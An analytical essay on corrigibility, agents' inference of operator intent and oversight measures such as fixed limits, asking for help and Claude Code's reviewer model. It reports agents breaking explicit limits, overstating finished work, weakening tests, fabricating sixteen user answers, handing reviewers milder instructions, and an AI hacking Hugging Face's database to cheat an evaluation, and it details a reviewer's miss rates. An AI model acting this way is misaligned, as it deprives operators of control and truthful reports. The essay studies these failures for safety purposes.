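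Another commenter thought that these distortions would be existentially bad only if they became permanent, and that corrigibility is meant to prevent that. Wei Dai didn't see why it would, since an operator who didn't want to hear objections could use a perfectly obedient AI to make her present views permanent. If the AI had instead learned her values, people could at least examine what it had learned about her attitude to criticism, and perhaps see the danger.

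The process could also have more than one outcome, because an AI affects the society that people grow up in, and those people then correct the AI. A commenter asked whether a series of steps, each acceptable to the people of its time, could lead to an outcome that people today would rightly reject. In the commenter's example, everyone ends up with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre, so nobody objects. Others doubted that a person has "true values" unless careful reflection would lead her to roughly the same values each time.

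Wei Dai's objection is a small worry for the shop. The manager might be wrong about what her customers want, but an AI that follows her closely is unlikely to change what she values. The objection becomes more serious as the AI gains influence over the people who correct it. Much of Christiano's argument still holds, since correction would still bring the agent closer to what the operator says she wants.

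### A ship tested on a lake

In December 2025, Jeremy Gillen disputed the other half of the argument, that people and a cooperative AI will find the AI's faults. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, he asks the reader to imagine building a new kind of cargo ship. The builder can test the ship as often as he likes, but only on a lake. He then has to promise his customer that it will survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear.

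In early tests on the lake, the ship leaks or handles badly under load, and he fixes these faults until it passes every test. But the lake has no great waves and no salt, and nothing on the ship has had time to rust. To prepare for the ocean, he has to estimate the worst stresses a storm could cause, work out how strong each part must be, and test the parts separately. If he only repairs what goes wrong on the lake, he will stop finding faults long before the ship is ready.

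The lake stands for the period when an AI has little power, has learned little since its training and hasn't thought much about itself. The ocean stands for the period after it has helped run perhaps ten large research projects, improved its own design with its engineers' approval, and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen expects engineers to remove every fault they can detect in the first period and then have nothing left to work on, even though the faults that matter in the second period remain.

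When engineers see bad behaviour in a machine learning system, the easiest response is to train it on examples until the behaviour stops. That may remove the cause, or it may only teach the system to pass the tests, and the engineers usually can't tell which. If the training only hid the fault, they have also lost the behaviour that revealed it.

The model of correction and drift can represent this. Suppose drift adds 0.01 each round to the gap that testers can see and 0.01 to the gap they can't, and correction removes a tenth of the visible gap each round. Starting from zero, the visible gap levels off near 0.1 within about 30 rounds, so the agent looks stable to the testers. By then the hidden gap has reached 0.3 and is still rising by 0.01 a round.

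One of Gillen's examples, based on human psychology, is a mind that seeks the approval of an imagined overseer, but consults the overseer only when it believes the overseer knows more. During testing the overseer always knows more, so the mind behaves well. As the mind learns, this condition is met less often, so it consults the overseer less and eventually stops, even though no one removed the check.

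A cooperative AI should report such a fault if it foresees it, but Gillen argues that for the most important changes the AI, like the engineers, can only guess how it will behave under conditions it hasn't met. It also can't easily redesign its training to remove the fault permanently.

A commenter asked whether there could be a period when the AI has begun to notice a problem but still wants to report it. Gillen agreed that there could be, and thought that in the case of the imagined overseer the change might be slow enough for the AI to report the problem. But he expected the change to be sudden in most cases, because people who see that a habit works against them usually stop endorsing it at once. The commenter pointed out that people often follow such habits for years, and that many lose their religion in stages, during which a pastor could intervene. Gillen found this a decent analogy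 and agreed that intervention could sometimes work.

Other replies concerned the ship. One commenter observed that engineers can test how bolts will hold up after ten years of rust by leaving them in warm seawater for a month. Safety engineering has many such methods, and AI safety may develop its own. This is a good reply, but it depends on knowing that bolts rust and what speeds up rusting. Gillen complains that researchers don't yet have comparable knowledge of how an AI's goals change. Herd suggested, though he didn't believe it himself, that the ocean might be similar enough to the lake that building the ship twice as strong as the lake requires would be enough.

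A third commenter expected the AI to do more of the correcting itself as it grew more capable. The commenter argued that an AI that reasons well should respond to strong evidence against its beliefs about people by looking for an explanation it hadn't considered, as physicists did when observations stopped fitting Newton's laws. Gillen replied that such an AI would stop being correctable after enough learning, which brought the two back to the dispute over fully updated deference.

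Gillen also considers reading the AI's written reasoning as it works, but many of the changes he fears wouldn't appear there in advance, just as a person doesn't write down a bias they haven't examined. When worrying passages do appear, he expects developers to retrain the AI until such passages become rare, and then to trust it with more.

He concludes that this path is "near guaranteed to fail". He reached this estimate by repeatedly imagining designs that would pass every test and then go wrong, and he admits that someone who looks for flaws this way may overestimate how likely they are. Nobody else can check the result without repeating the exercise. His explanation of how testing becomes less effective is easier to check, and it also applies to ordinary agents. A manager who corrects every mistake she notices will be left with an agent that makes only the mistakes she doesn't notice.

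An ordinary shop, though, regularly operates in real conditions, where customer complaints reveal faults that no test anticipated. Gillen's argument is much stronger where the first serious failure would leave no chance for correction.

Herd largely agreed with Gillen, commenting on the post that there "really isn't much of a basin" and that "The AGI is on your side, until it isn't." He still expected real help from AI of roughly human ability that believes itself to be aligned, at least until it reasons that it isn't. He also thought that fairly small changes to current methods might be enough to make the difference. Gillen hopes that engineers will realise how little they can detect, and then pause to develop systems whose beliefs and desires people can read.

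### Harms's second thoughts

Gillen had also persuaded Harms, who published a criticism of his own proposal in 2025. Harms now thinks the picture of a basin is incomplete because two minds can be close in one sense and very far apart in another. In the picture, minds are close if they are similarly corrigible, so a near miss lies close to the target. For engineers, two minds are close if a small change to the software turns one into the other.

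He imagines that no neural network can be perfectly corrigible, though some can come close. Such a network would seem to be almost at the bottom of the basin. To reach the bottom, its developers would have to abandon neural networks and build a different kind of mind, which could easily be outside the basin. One commenter didn't think this was a serious objection, because developers making a large change would just have to be careful to land in the basin again. Another asked how the developers would know whether they had landed in it.

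Harms also found a serious mistake in his mathematics. He had tried to define the power that an AI should give a person as the difference between how well things go, by her values, when her request follows from those values and when it follows from other values drawn at random. In a simplified version, let f(w, r) be the outcome when a person wants w but makes the request of someone who wants r. Then

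power = E[v(f(v′, v))] − E[v(f(v′, v′))],

where v and v′ are two sets of values drawn independently from the same distribution, and v also scores the outcome.

Suppose people want either tea or coffee, with equal probability. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and a wrecked kitchen −10. An AI that always serves the requested drink scores 0.5. Another AI wrecks the kitchen whenever the request matches what the person wants, and serves the requested drink otherwise. It scores 5.5, because the second term is subtracted, so disasters in that term raise the score. Since people normally request what they want, this AI would wreck nearly every kitchen.

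No researcher who read the original proposal seems to have noticed this, though Harms says few people examined the mathematics. He found it more than a year later while working on a small example. The proposal was meant to let people recover from errors in an AI's goals, but an AI built to this formula would have had a reason to stop them.

Harms discarded the formula but kept the basic strategy. He still thinks that narrowly missing corrigibility is more likely to be recoverable than narrowly missing human values. But he has little hope that developers will reach corrigibility by testing and repair unless they first have a much better theory of how minds work.

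One commenter wanted corrigible AI for a more limited purpose, as a research assistant that could tell its developers their safety plans were bad instead of telling them what they wanted to hear. The commenter never expected the method to work for AI of unlimited ability. They put the chance of building such an assistant, with abilities near the top of the human range, at between 10% and 75% if developers made a reasonable effort. They said the range was so wide because they hadn't thought much about it yet.

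## What current agents do

Christiano's argument depends on the agent noticing when it may have misunderstood its operator and saying so. Several research groups have tested whether current agents do this by leaving something out of a task and seeing whether the agent asks about it.

### Asking about what the task leaves out

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio, and wrote seven versions of each. One version told the agent everything it needed. The other six left the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the limits on the agent's actions either ambiguous or unstated. They judged every run against the full task, including any limits the agent had not been told about. They ran each version three times with every pairing of five models and four harnesses, the programs that connect a model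 to its tools, for 20,160 runs in all.

| What the instructions lack | Finished the task | Kept within the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Clear limits (stated ambiguously) | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Any mention of the limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents usually failed to finish when they weren't given a goal, but they rarely broke a limit. Those that weren't given the limits finished as often as ever, but broke at least one limit in every run they finished.

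Huang and colleagues recorded the agents' questions but didn't answer them. To estimate how much answers would have helped, they replaced each run in which an agent asked something with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. The share of runs that did both would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% with the goal missing, and from zero to 3.2% with the limits missing. The gain is probably smaller for limits because a missing limit doesn't hold up the work as a missing goal does. The shop's agent, for example, could halve the checkout servers without knowing how its manager felt about customers.

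The 4.7% is better evidence of a missing check, since the agents seldom asked whether they were allowed to use the tools that reached protected information. It doesn't measure how often they misunderstood, because some versions of the tasks omitted the sentence that forbade using those tools, and a careful contractor might have used a few of them too. How often the agents asked depended on the harness, not the model alone. In one harness they asked in 26.6% of runs on incomplete tasks, and in the other three they asked in 8.5% to 10.7%.

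An agent can get the right result without asking the user a question it should have asked. *EgoUseBench* (2026) gives agents a request, a series of first-person images and a website, and 28 of its tasks test whether the agent clarifies which item the user means. On these tasks, four models ended with the right item in 78 of 112 runs. Reviewers read those 78 runs up to the moment of choice and found that in 69 of them, at least two items still fitted everything the agent had seen and heard. Only three choices followed an answer that settled which item the user meant. The agents may have been good at guessing, but a score based only on the result can't distinguish a good guess from a proper check.

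Asking the wrong questions doesn't help much either. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some of their requirements unsaid. Most of the omissions were in tasks about finding information, where only two models asked a question in more than 5% of cases: GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%). Across all models, 24% of the 609 questions were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already said, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement. Among attempts at the same task, those in which the agent asked a question did better for four models and worse for five.

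The simulated user caused part of the problem, because 9% of its answers contradicted the task and 78% added details that weren't in it. Agents also asked more often on tasks that were harder to begin with. They did respond when users plainly asked to be consulted. On tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review the action first, and in 16% of cases where the user told them to go ahead.

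An agent can do much better work when it asks questions and gets reliable answers. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 software projects based on real Upwork freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request and an instruction to clarify the important details with another model, which plays the client. The agent must then build the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna's software passed every test on 6% of the projects when the model couldn't ask questions, 49% when it could, and 75% when it started with the complete requirements. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, reached 67% after asking questions.

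Li and colleagues also tested how well the agents understood the client's answers by giving a separate copy of each agent the same conversation and asking it what the client wanted. Depending on the model, the agents got wrong 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that were missing from the original request but that the client had fully explained by the end of the conversation. If a project had five such requirements and the errors were independent, an agent would misunderstand at least one in 13% to 28% of projects.

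These misunderstandings often showed up in the software, which passed the relevant tests for 86% to 91% of the requirements that the agent explained correctly, but only 34% to 68% of those it explained wrongly. This supports Herd's advice to ask an agent how it interprets its instructions, though the graders had a list of correct answers and an operator would have to recognise a wrong answer without one.

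### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers half a million sessions between people and Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than people's interruptions did.

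Anthropic also sorted the reasons:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct the agent or tell it a technical detail it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | The agent took too long, hung or did too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
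| To ask for credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The increase with complexity suggests that the agent has some sense of when it is unsure. Anthropic is cautious about this conclusion because Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and some stops may come from product features such as a planning mode. Many stops also have little to do with intent. For example, an agent that asks for a password can't continue without one, like the agents in *AM-Bench* that had no goal.

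Counting Claude's questions doesn't show when it should have asked and didn't. Interruptions in which users corrected Claude are better evidence of that, but they include only the mistakes somebody noticed in time. Claude also classified the reasons for the interruptions, and Anthropic couldn't read the underlying conversations because of its privacy rules. If Claude misunderstood why a user stepped in, it could easily make the same mistake when classifying the interruption.

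People change how they supervise the agent as they get used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They watch for trouble instead of approving each step. That may be sensible, but a person who intervenes only after something looks wrong relies more on the agent to ask before it does anything irreversible.

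### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Most of these tests give the agent its task in one message, but people often explain what they want a little at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested how this affects a model. They split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. One of their problems asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long the boy will take to get ready for a snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later turns.

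All 15 models did much worse when the instruction came in parts, even just two. Laban and Hayashi report an average drop of 39% in their abstract and a fall from 90% to 65% in their introduction. Those figures don't quite agree, but the loss is large by either one. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse, and the main change was a wider gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task. The models guessed at missing details, gave a finished answer too early, and then relied on that answer when they should have revised it.

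Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models do worse in multi-turn conversations because they misread what the user wants. They separate a model's chance of success into the chance that it infers the right intent from the conversation and the chance that it can then do the task. The second should stay roughly the same however the instruction arrives, so they attribute the drop in performance to the first. In their account, a model that lacks information guesses what an average user would want. The simulated user doesn't object and supplies the next detail, which the model takes as confirmation.

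The shop's agent made the same mistake when it took its manager's yes to deleting some backups as approval of the whole move.

Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models can't solve the problem, because the information that would identify the user's intent isn't in the conversation. This explains well why a model's first guess is wrong, but it explains the final answer in these experiments less well, because Laban and Hayashi made sure that the user had supplied everything by the end. By then, the model had enough information to discard its guess but didn't.

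To fix this, Liu and colleagues add a second model that rewrites the conversation as one complete instruction before the first model sees it. The second model follows guidelines that a third model writes by comparing failed conversations with successful ones. One such guideline is that a user who hasn't approved an answer isn't satisfied with it. Liu and colleagues report that this recovers much of the loss, in models including the more recent GPT-5.2. If so, misreading the conversation probably causes much of that loss. But the rewriting model has its own idea of the user's intent, and any error in that idea will affect both the work and any check that uses the rewritten instruction.

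### Drift from an assigned goal

An agent may also start with the right goal and drift from it. In a *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift, Arike and colleagues measure how far an agent departs from a neutral baseline when its surroundings offer competing goals, or after it has pursued a different goal for a while as a means to its own. All the agents they tested tended to drift more on long tasks that required them to adapt and put them under pressure to change course. The agents also became more inclined to continue the patterns already in their record as a long task went on. Sinha and colleagues' models similarly made more arithmetic errors after reading a record full of them.

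Newer agents are much steadier. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put them in charge of a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation, with the goal of maximising its profits. They kept to that goal well, even under pressure to abandon it. But when they started with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often adopted the drift instead of correcting it.

These results matter wherever one agent takes over another's work or a new version reads its predecessor's notes. They suggest that an operator who upgrades to a steadier model halfway through a job should, if the job allows it, have the new model start again from her original instructions, without the old record. Given that record, the new model may not detect that the old one had gone wrong.

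The experiments don't show why the agents follow the record. The new agent might take it as evidence of what the operator wants, since nobody stopped the earlier agent. That would be a wrong idea of intent, though a reasonable one in some workplaces. Or the new agent might be continuing a pattern without any view about the operator. Telling it explicitly that the operator disapproved of the earlier trades would help distinguish these explanations, because that should correct an agent that had misread the operator but might not affect one that was only continuing the pattern.

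### What developers object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for failures in the records of 20,574 real coding sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. A failure counted only if the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A language model extracted the cases, and a second pass removed about half as unsupported, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked a sample and judged 93% of the cases in it genuine.

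| What went wrong | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit limit | 38% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| It misreported its own work | 23% |
| It wrote faulty code | 18% |
| It misdiagnosed the technical problem | 12% |
| It went beyond the request | 10% |
| It ran a command incorrectly | 3% |

Most of the misreadings were plausible. For example, one agent was asked for pagination and built a page that kept loading as the user scrolled, but the developer wanted numbered pages. In 44% of the misreadings, the developer's instruction left out something that affected the result, though a case could belong to several categories.

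Developers therefore objected more often when an agent ignored their instructions than when it misunderstood something they hadn't stated. Some of the limits that agents broke were about when to check with the developer. Some agents marked tasks as done without the approval the developer had required, and others kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to.

These categories are less distinct than they look in the table. One agent turned a request for a minimal database change into a full migration. It may have ignored the limit or had a different idea of what "minimal" allowed. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 27% of the failures, and their two human experts agreed on the cause only 65% of the time. The count also leaves out every misreading that developers missed or fixed without comment.

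In about 90% of the failures, the developer lost time or trust but the system was undamaged. Only 11 failures caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those the agent had crossed an explicit boundary, for example by publishing a release without confirmation or deleting work that nobody had saved. But developers did much of the checking. Where the record showed how a failure ended, the agent corrected itself without prompting in 3% of cases and after the developer objected in 91%.

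Failures per turn became rarer over the period, but a growing share of them involved broken limits or misreported work. After a session with a failure, the next session in the same project also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. Misreadings that persisted between sessions could explain this difference, but so could some projects being harder than others.

### Reports of success

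A developer can object only to what she knows about, and she often learns what an agent did from its own report. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that on long and difficult tasks, the agents often stopped early, said they had finished, and played down or didn't mention what they had skipped. He gave them unusually hard work with little supervision, so he expected to see more of this than most people would.

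When he asked one of these agents whether it had carried out all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. This is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the task, because the agent could correctly compare its work with the instructions but didn't do so, or didn't mention the result, until asked. He suspects that training rewarded work for looking complete where graders couldn't easily tell whether it was. He hadn't seen these agents tell a clear, obviously deliberate lie.

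He also had separate copies of the model review the work. This helped, particularly on simpler tasks and when he told the reviewer not to trust existing descriptions. But agents that started their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that produced milder reviews. Some reports convinced reviewers that the agent had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewers had been told to look for that kind of cheating. In those cases, the reviewer shared the agent's error because it had taken its facts from the agent.

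*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research organisation Transluce, roughly estimates how often this happens. A language model read 8,600 real coding sessions, and a second model argued against each severe finding. The researchers found severe cases of overstated success in 1.8% of sessions, and severe cases of an agent weakening a test or review without permission in 1.9%. Some of these sessions come from a public collection that Tang and colleagues also used, so the two studies aren't independent. Nearly half of the severe cases of weakened review came from a single user, who had written unusually detailed rules that the agents could break.

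An agent's written reasoning sometimes shows what it knew. One agent ignored a limit it knew about. It noted that the user had explicitly asked for a particular workflow and that it ought to respect this, but decided the fix was too small to need the full process and made the change directly. An agent could also believe that the user wouldn't mind a shortcut on a small change, and some users do seem not to mind. One agent repeatedly bypassed the project's protections to merge code, and its user just asked for more changes. The researchers couldn't always tell whether such users had agreed to the shortcut or given up objecting.

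### Sixteen questions without an answer

One of the Transluce cases closely resembles the failure in the shop example. A user started a planning process in which an agent would interview him about a project and record his decisions, which other agents would then treat as settled. The agent asked sixteen questions, but the tool for asking them was broken, so the user never saw them. For each question, the agent got back an acknowledgement that contained no answer.

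After every empty reply, the agent reasoned that the user had selected an option. It told him this was his choice, recorded it as a decision, and went on to the next question. At the end, it summarized the decisions it had attributed to him. He replied that he was confused about why nobody had asked him anything.

Measured by the number of questions it asked, this agent checked its understanding sixteen times. The trigger worked and the agent asked the questions the process called for, but it received no answers and made up its own. Whatever it knew about users or the project, it could record only guesses about what this user wanted. Other agents would then have read those guesses as instructions.

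Transluce classed the case as severe because the agent had no basis for what it wrote, which made it fabrication rather than an honest error. It is unclear from the record whether the agent registered that the replies were empty. It may have filled in the most likely choice without noticing. The result was the same for the user either way, and it did little damage because he objected and the agent's changes were easy to undo. A simple program that rejected blank answers would have stopped the agent at the first question, without any information about what the user wanted.

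### The intrusion at Hugging Face

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* also mentions a much more serious case, in which AI from OpenAI hacked into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The researchers describe the hack as an attempt to cheat on an evaluation.

An agent with that motive could have known that the database was out of bounds and used it anyway to get a better score. It could also have wrongly believed that its operator intended to allow anything that raised its score. The word "cheat" suggests the first explanation, but the motive alone doesn't rule out the second. In either case, the agent's own judgement of what was allowed didn't stop it.

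## Checks that do not depend on the agent's own reading of intent

An operator who wants to rely less on an agent's judgement of what is allowed can fix limits in advance, make the agent ask whenever a situation is unfamiliar, have a second program review its actions, or approve them herself. Each method makes the check less dependent on the agent's model of intent, but usually still requires some interpretation.

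### Fixed limits and approval points

If the shop's manager had given her agent a cloud account without permission to change the checkout servers, the cloud provider would have refused the command on Friday evening, whatever the agent took "irreversible" to mean. To get the change made, the agent would have had to ask her.

This limit protects only what she thought of. After last winter she would surely have thought of the checkout page, but perhaps not product search. It also blocks changes she would welcome, such as adding servers during a sale while she is asleep.

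She could write the limit as an instruction instead, but then the agent has to interpret it.

| Limit | What the agent has to interpret |
|---|---|
| "Ask before anything irreversible" | What she means by "irreversible" |
| "Ask before any change that affects the checkout page" | Which changes affect it |
| "Ask before changing any server on this list" | Very little, but it has to obey |
| The account can't change the servers on the list | Nothing |

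The lower rows leave the agent less to interpret but require the manager to foresee more. If the checkout page depends on a database she forgot to list, the second limit covers it but the last two don't. A clear instruction also protects her only if the agent follows it, and the most common failure in Tang and colleagues' coding sessions was agents breaking limits.

Developers set limits of this kind for their models too. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them to obey users and developers except in specific categories of request, where they must refuse or give a safer answer. It also tells them to control side effects, stay within bounds and express uncertainty, to reduce the harm from mistakes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in the details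 itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. This is sensible, but the agent has to decide which side effects are worth controlling, so the shop's agent could claim to have controlled every one it knew the manager cared about.

Anthropic's Claude Code limits tools according to what they can do. By default, it asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. In "auto mode", automatic checks replace most of these requests. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fixed list lets it use tools that can't change anything, such as file search. It can also edit files inside the project, where users can review the edits through version control. Applying these two rules doesn't require knowing what the user wants.

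Users can weaken such limits without meaning to. Many add a rule that lets the agent run any Python program without asking, so that they have fewer actions to approve. But a Python program can delete files, send data or change a server, so the rule permits nearly everything. Auto mode ignores rules this broad, though Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

Some of the newer limits apply even when the user asks for the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies", actions that auto mode should never approve, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Auto mode also looks up whether a code repository is public, private or trusted before the agent sends anything to it, because a command that is routine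 with one repository can cause a leak with another.

That lookup replaces a question about intent, "Would she mind?", with a question about the world, "Can outsiders read this?", which a program can answer much more reliably. Deciding which files are confidential still takes some interpretation, but misreading the user's last message no longer matters much.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

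Fixed limits can't cover situations nobody foresaw. An agent could instead ask for help whenever a situation is unlike any it has seen, without first judging whether the operator would care. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out when this is safe.

In their model, an agent faces a long series of situations. In each one, it can either act or ask a mentor, who shows it what she would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding a catastrophe, meaning harm that nobody can repair. The agent's overall chance of safety is the product of these probabilities, so small risks compound, as they do over any long task. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor.

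The goal is an agent that becomes almost as safe as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. The paper's first result is that no agent can guarantee both in general. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe each time it is used. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent predict it in any other. Over a million steps, an agent that asks only a few hundred questions guesses wrongly about half the time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million, although the mentor would certainly have avoided it. Asking more often doesn't help in the long run if the rate of asking still falls towards zero, because for any such agent there is a finer division of the range on which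 it fails.

The agent can succeed under two assumptions. One is that the mentor's choice in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Here μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action a in situation x, m(x) is what the mentor would do there, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two situations, and L is a constant. The dial satisfies this assumption, so it isn't enough by itself. The other is that the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples. The agent then works as follows:

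1. A standard learning algorithm proposes the action that the mentor would probably take.
2. The agent finds the most similar past situation in which it asked and the mentor took that action.
3. If even that situation is too different, the agent asks again, does what the mentor would do and records it.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random now and then, to keep learning.

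The learning algorithm makes wrong actions rare, and the similarity test limits the harm from each one. As the series gets longer, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's approaches zero, and so does the share of situations in which it asks for help.

This method would avoid two of the shop agent's mistakes, wording a question badly and misreading the reply, because the mentor demonstrates an action instead of answering a question. However, the manager would have to do that piece of the work herself, or at least decide exactly how it should be done.

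The measure of similarity still depends on the agent's idea of what matters. Suppose the manager once showed the agent that she would halve an idle group of test servers. If the agent compares servers only by number, price and time to restore, the checkout servers will look very similar and it will halve them too. It needs a measure that treats two servers as very different if customers depend on only one of them. Plaut and colleagues require only that a suitable measure exists and that the agent can use it to tell how far a new situation is from the old ones. This is less demanding than requiring a full model of the operator's intent, but it is still a demanding requirement.

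*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also do useful work. It starts from a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to a good state forever and the other to a bad one. The agent can't tell which is which without help. Under some earlier theories, an agent stuck in the bad state would have counted as a success, because it did as well as anyone could from there. The new paper compares the agent's whole run with one in which the mentor acts from the same starting point, so getting stuck counts against the agent. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking for help both fall to zero.

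Both can fall extremely slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the limit on questions over T steps grows in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

If one number describes each situation, the upper limit on the agent's questions is about 32,000 in a million steps, or 3%, ignoring constants. With ten numbers, the limit is 53%, and it wouldn't fall to 1% until about 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues expect that giving the agent examples beforehand would improve these limits a great deal. They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It in effect needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which researchers don't yet know how to build.

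### Pessimism about what might go wrong

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, get caution from the agent's beliefs instead of a measure of similarity. Their agent considers a very large set of possible worlds, each with its own account of what earns a reward. It gives each world a probability and updates these as it learns. To choose an action:

1. It takes the most probable worlds until their combined probability exceeds some level β, such as 95%.
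2. For each plan, it finds the world in that group where the plan would do worst.
3. It prefers the plan whose worst result is best.
4. It lets a mentor choose the action if every plan is worthless in the worst case, or if its beliefs suggest that the mentor might do sufficiently better.

The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to her falls to zero. The main safety result concerns any event that has never happened, such as the loss of the payroll records. With high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will never be the first to cause it. This holds even if the designers never thought of the event and couldn't have described it.

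The proof pairs the true world with a twin. The two are identical until the event happens, but after that the twin gives no reward ever again. Nothing the agent observes beforehand can distinguish them, so experience never rules the twin out. As long as the twin is in the group of worlds that the agent considers, causing the event looks worthless, and the agent does something else or defers to the mentor. The probability that this protection holds for the agent's whole lifetime is at least

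1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the probability that the agent gave the twin at the start.

The backup agent failed because it had given the operator's actual meaning a probability of zero. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this problem because it would give some probability to a world in which deleting the payroll records ruins everything, even though nobody had mentioned payroll. But w is likely to be tiny. If it is one in a million, β has to be 99.999999% to guarantee 99% protection. Letting the mentor act for a while first would help, because the agent would then start by giving the true world a higher probability.

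The theorem also requires the true world to be in the agent's set, and no real computer can do the calculations for a set large enough to make that a safe assumption. The theorem applies to good and bad events alike, so strong pessimism can keep an agent from doing something useful for the first time. It also covers only the first time an event happens. If the manager herself once deletes some payroll records that the company no longer needs, "payroll records deleted" is no longer unprecedented. The theorem may still protect against the agent deleting records that the company has to keep, but that is a different event with its own twin and its own value of w.

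However, the agent doesn't become a copy of its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and choosing heads earns twice as much as choosing tails. The pessimistic agent learns to choose heads more often than the mentor does, no matter how high β is.

### A separate program as reviewer

No current product comes with guarantees like these. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to review every action that the fixed rules don't already allow, including most commands. The second model blocks actions that seem dangerous and that the user didn't authorise.

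Anthropic designed the reviewer to avoid adopting the agent's interpretation of the task. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Otherwise, the agent might persuade it that the user had implicitly approved something earlier. When Anthropic restored the omitted text, the reviewer did worse on a test set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Its engineers think this was partly because the agent's explanations had influenced the reviewer's decisions. This supports giving a reviewer the user's instructions without the agent's explanations.

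When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the reviewer missed even fewer dangerous actions. But it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for, so Anthropic put the messages back.

The reviewer therefore has to interpret what the user authorised, and Anthropic tells it to do so strictly, treating anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of development in a code project). The agent found branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and tried to delete them. Auto mode should block this, because the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine.

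The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model looks again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic measured the errors with and without the second stage:

| Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Allowed an action that went too far (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
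| Allowed an artificial data leak (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Adding the careful reasoning stage removes most of the needless blocks but more than doubles the number of actions that go too far and are missed. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions that need review and 10 of them go too far. The first stage alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss fewer than one of the 10. Both stages together would block about 40 harmless actions and miss one or two. Most users would choose to use both stages, and many would probably switch the reviewer off after 850 needless interruptions. The 17% miss rate for both stages is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

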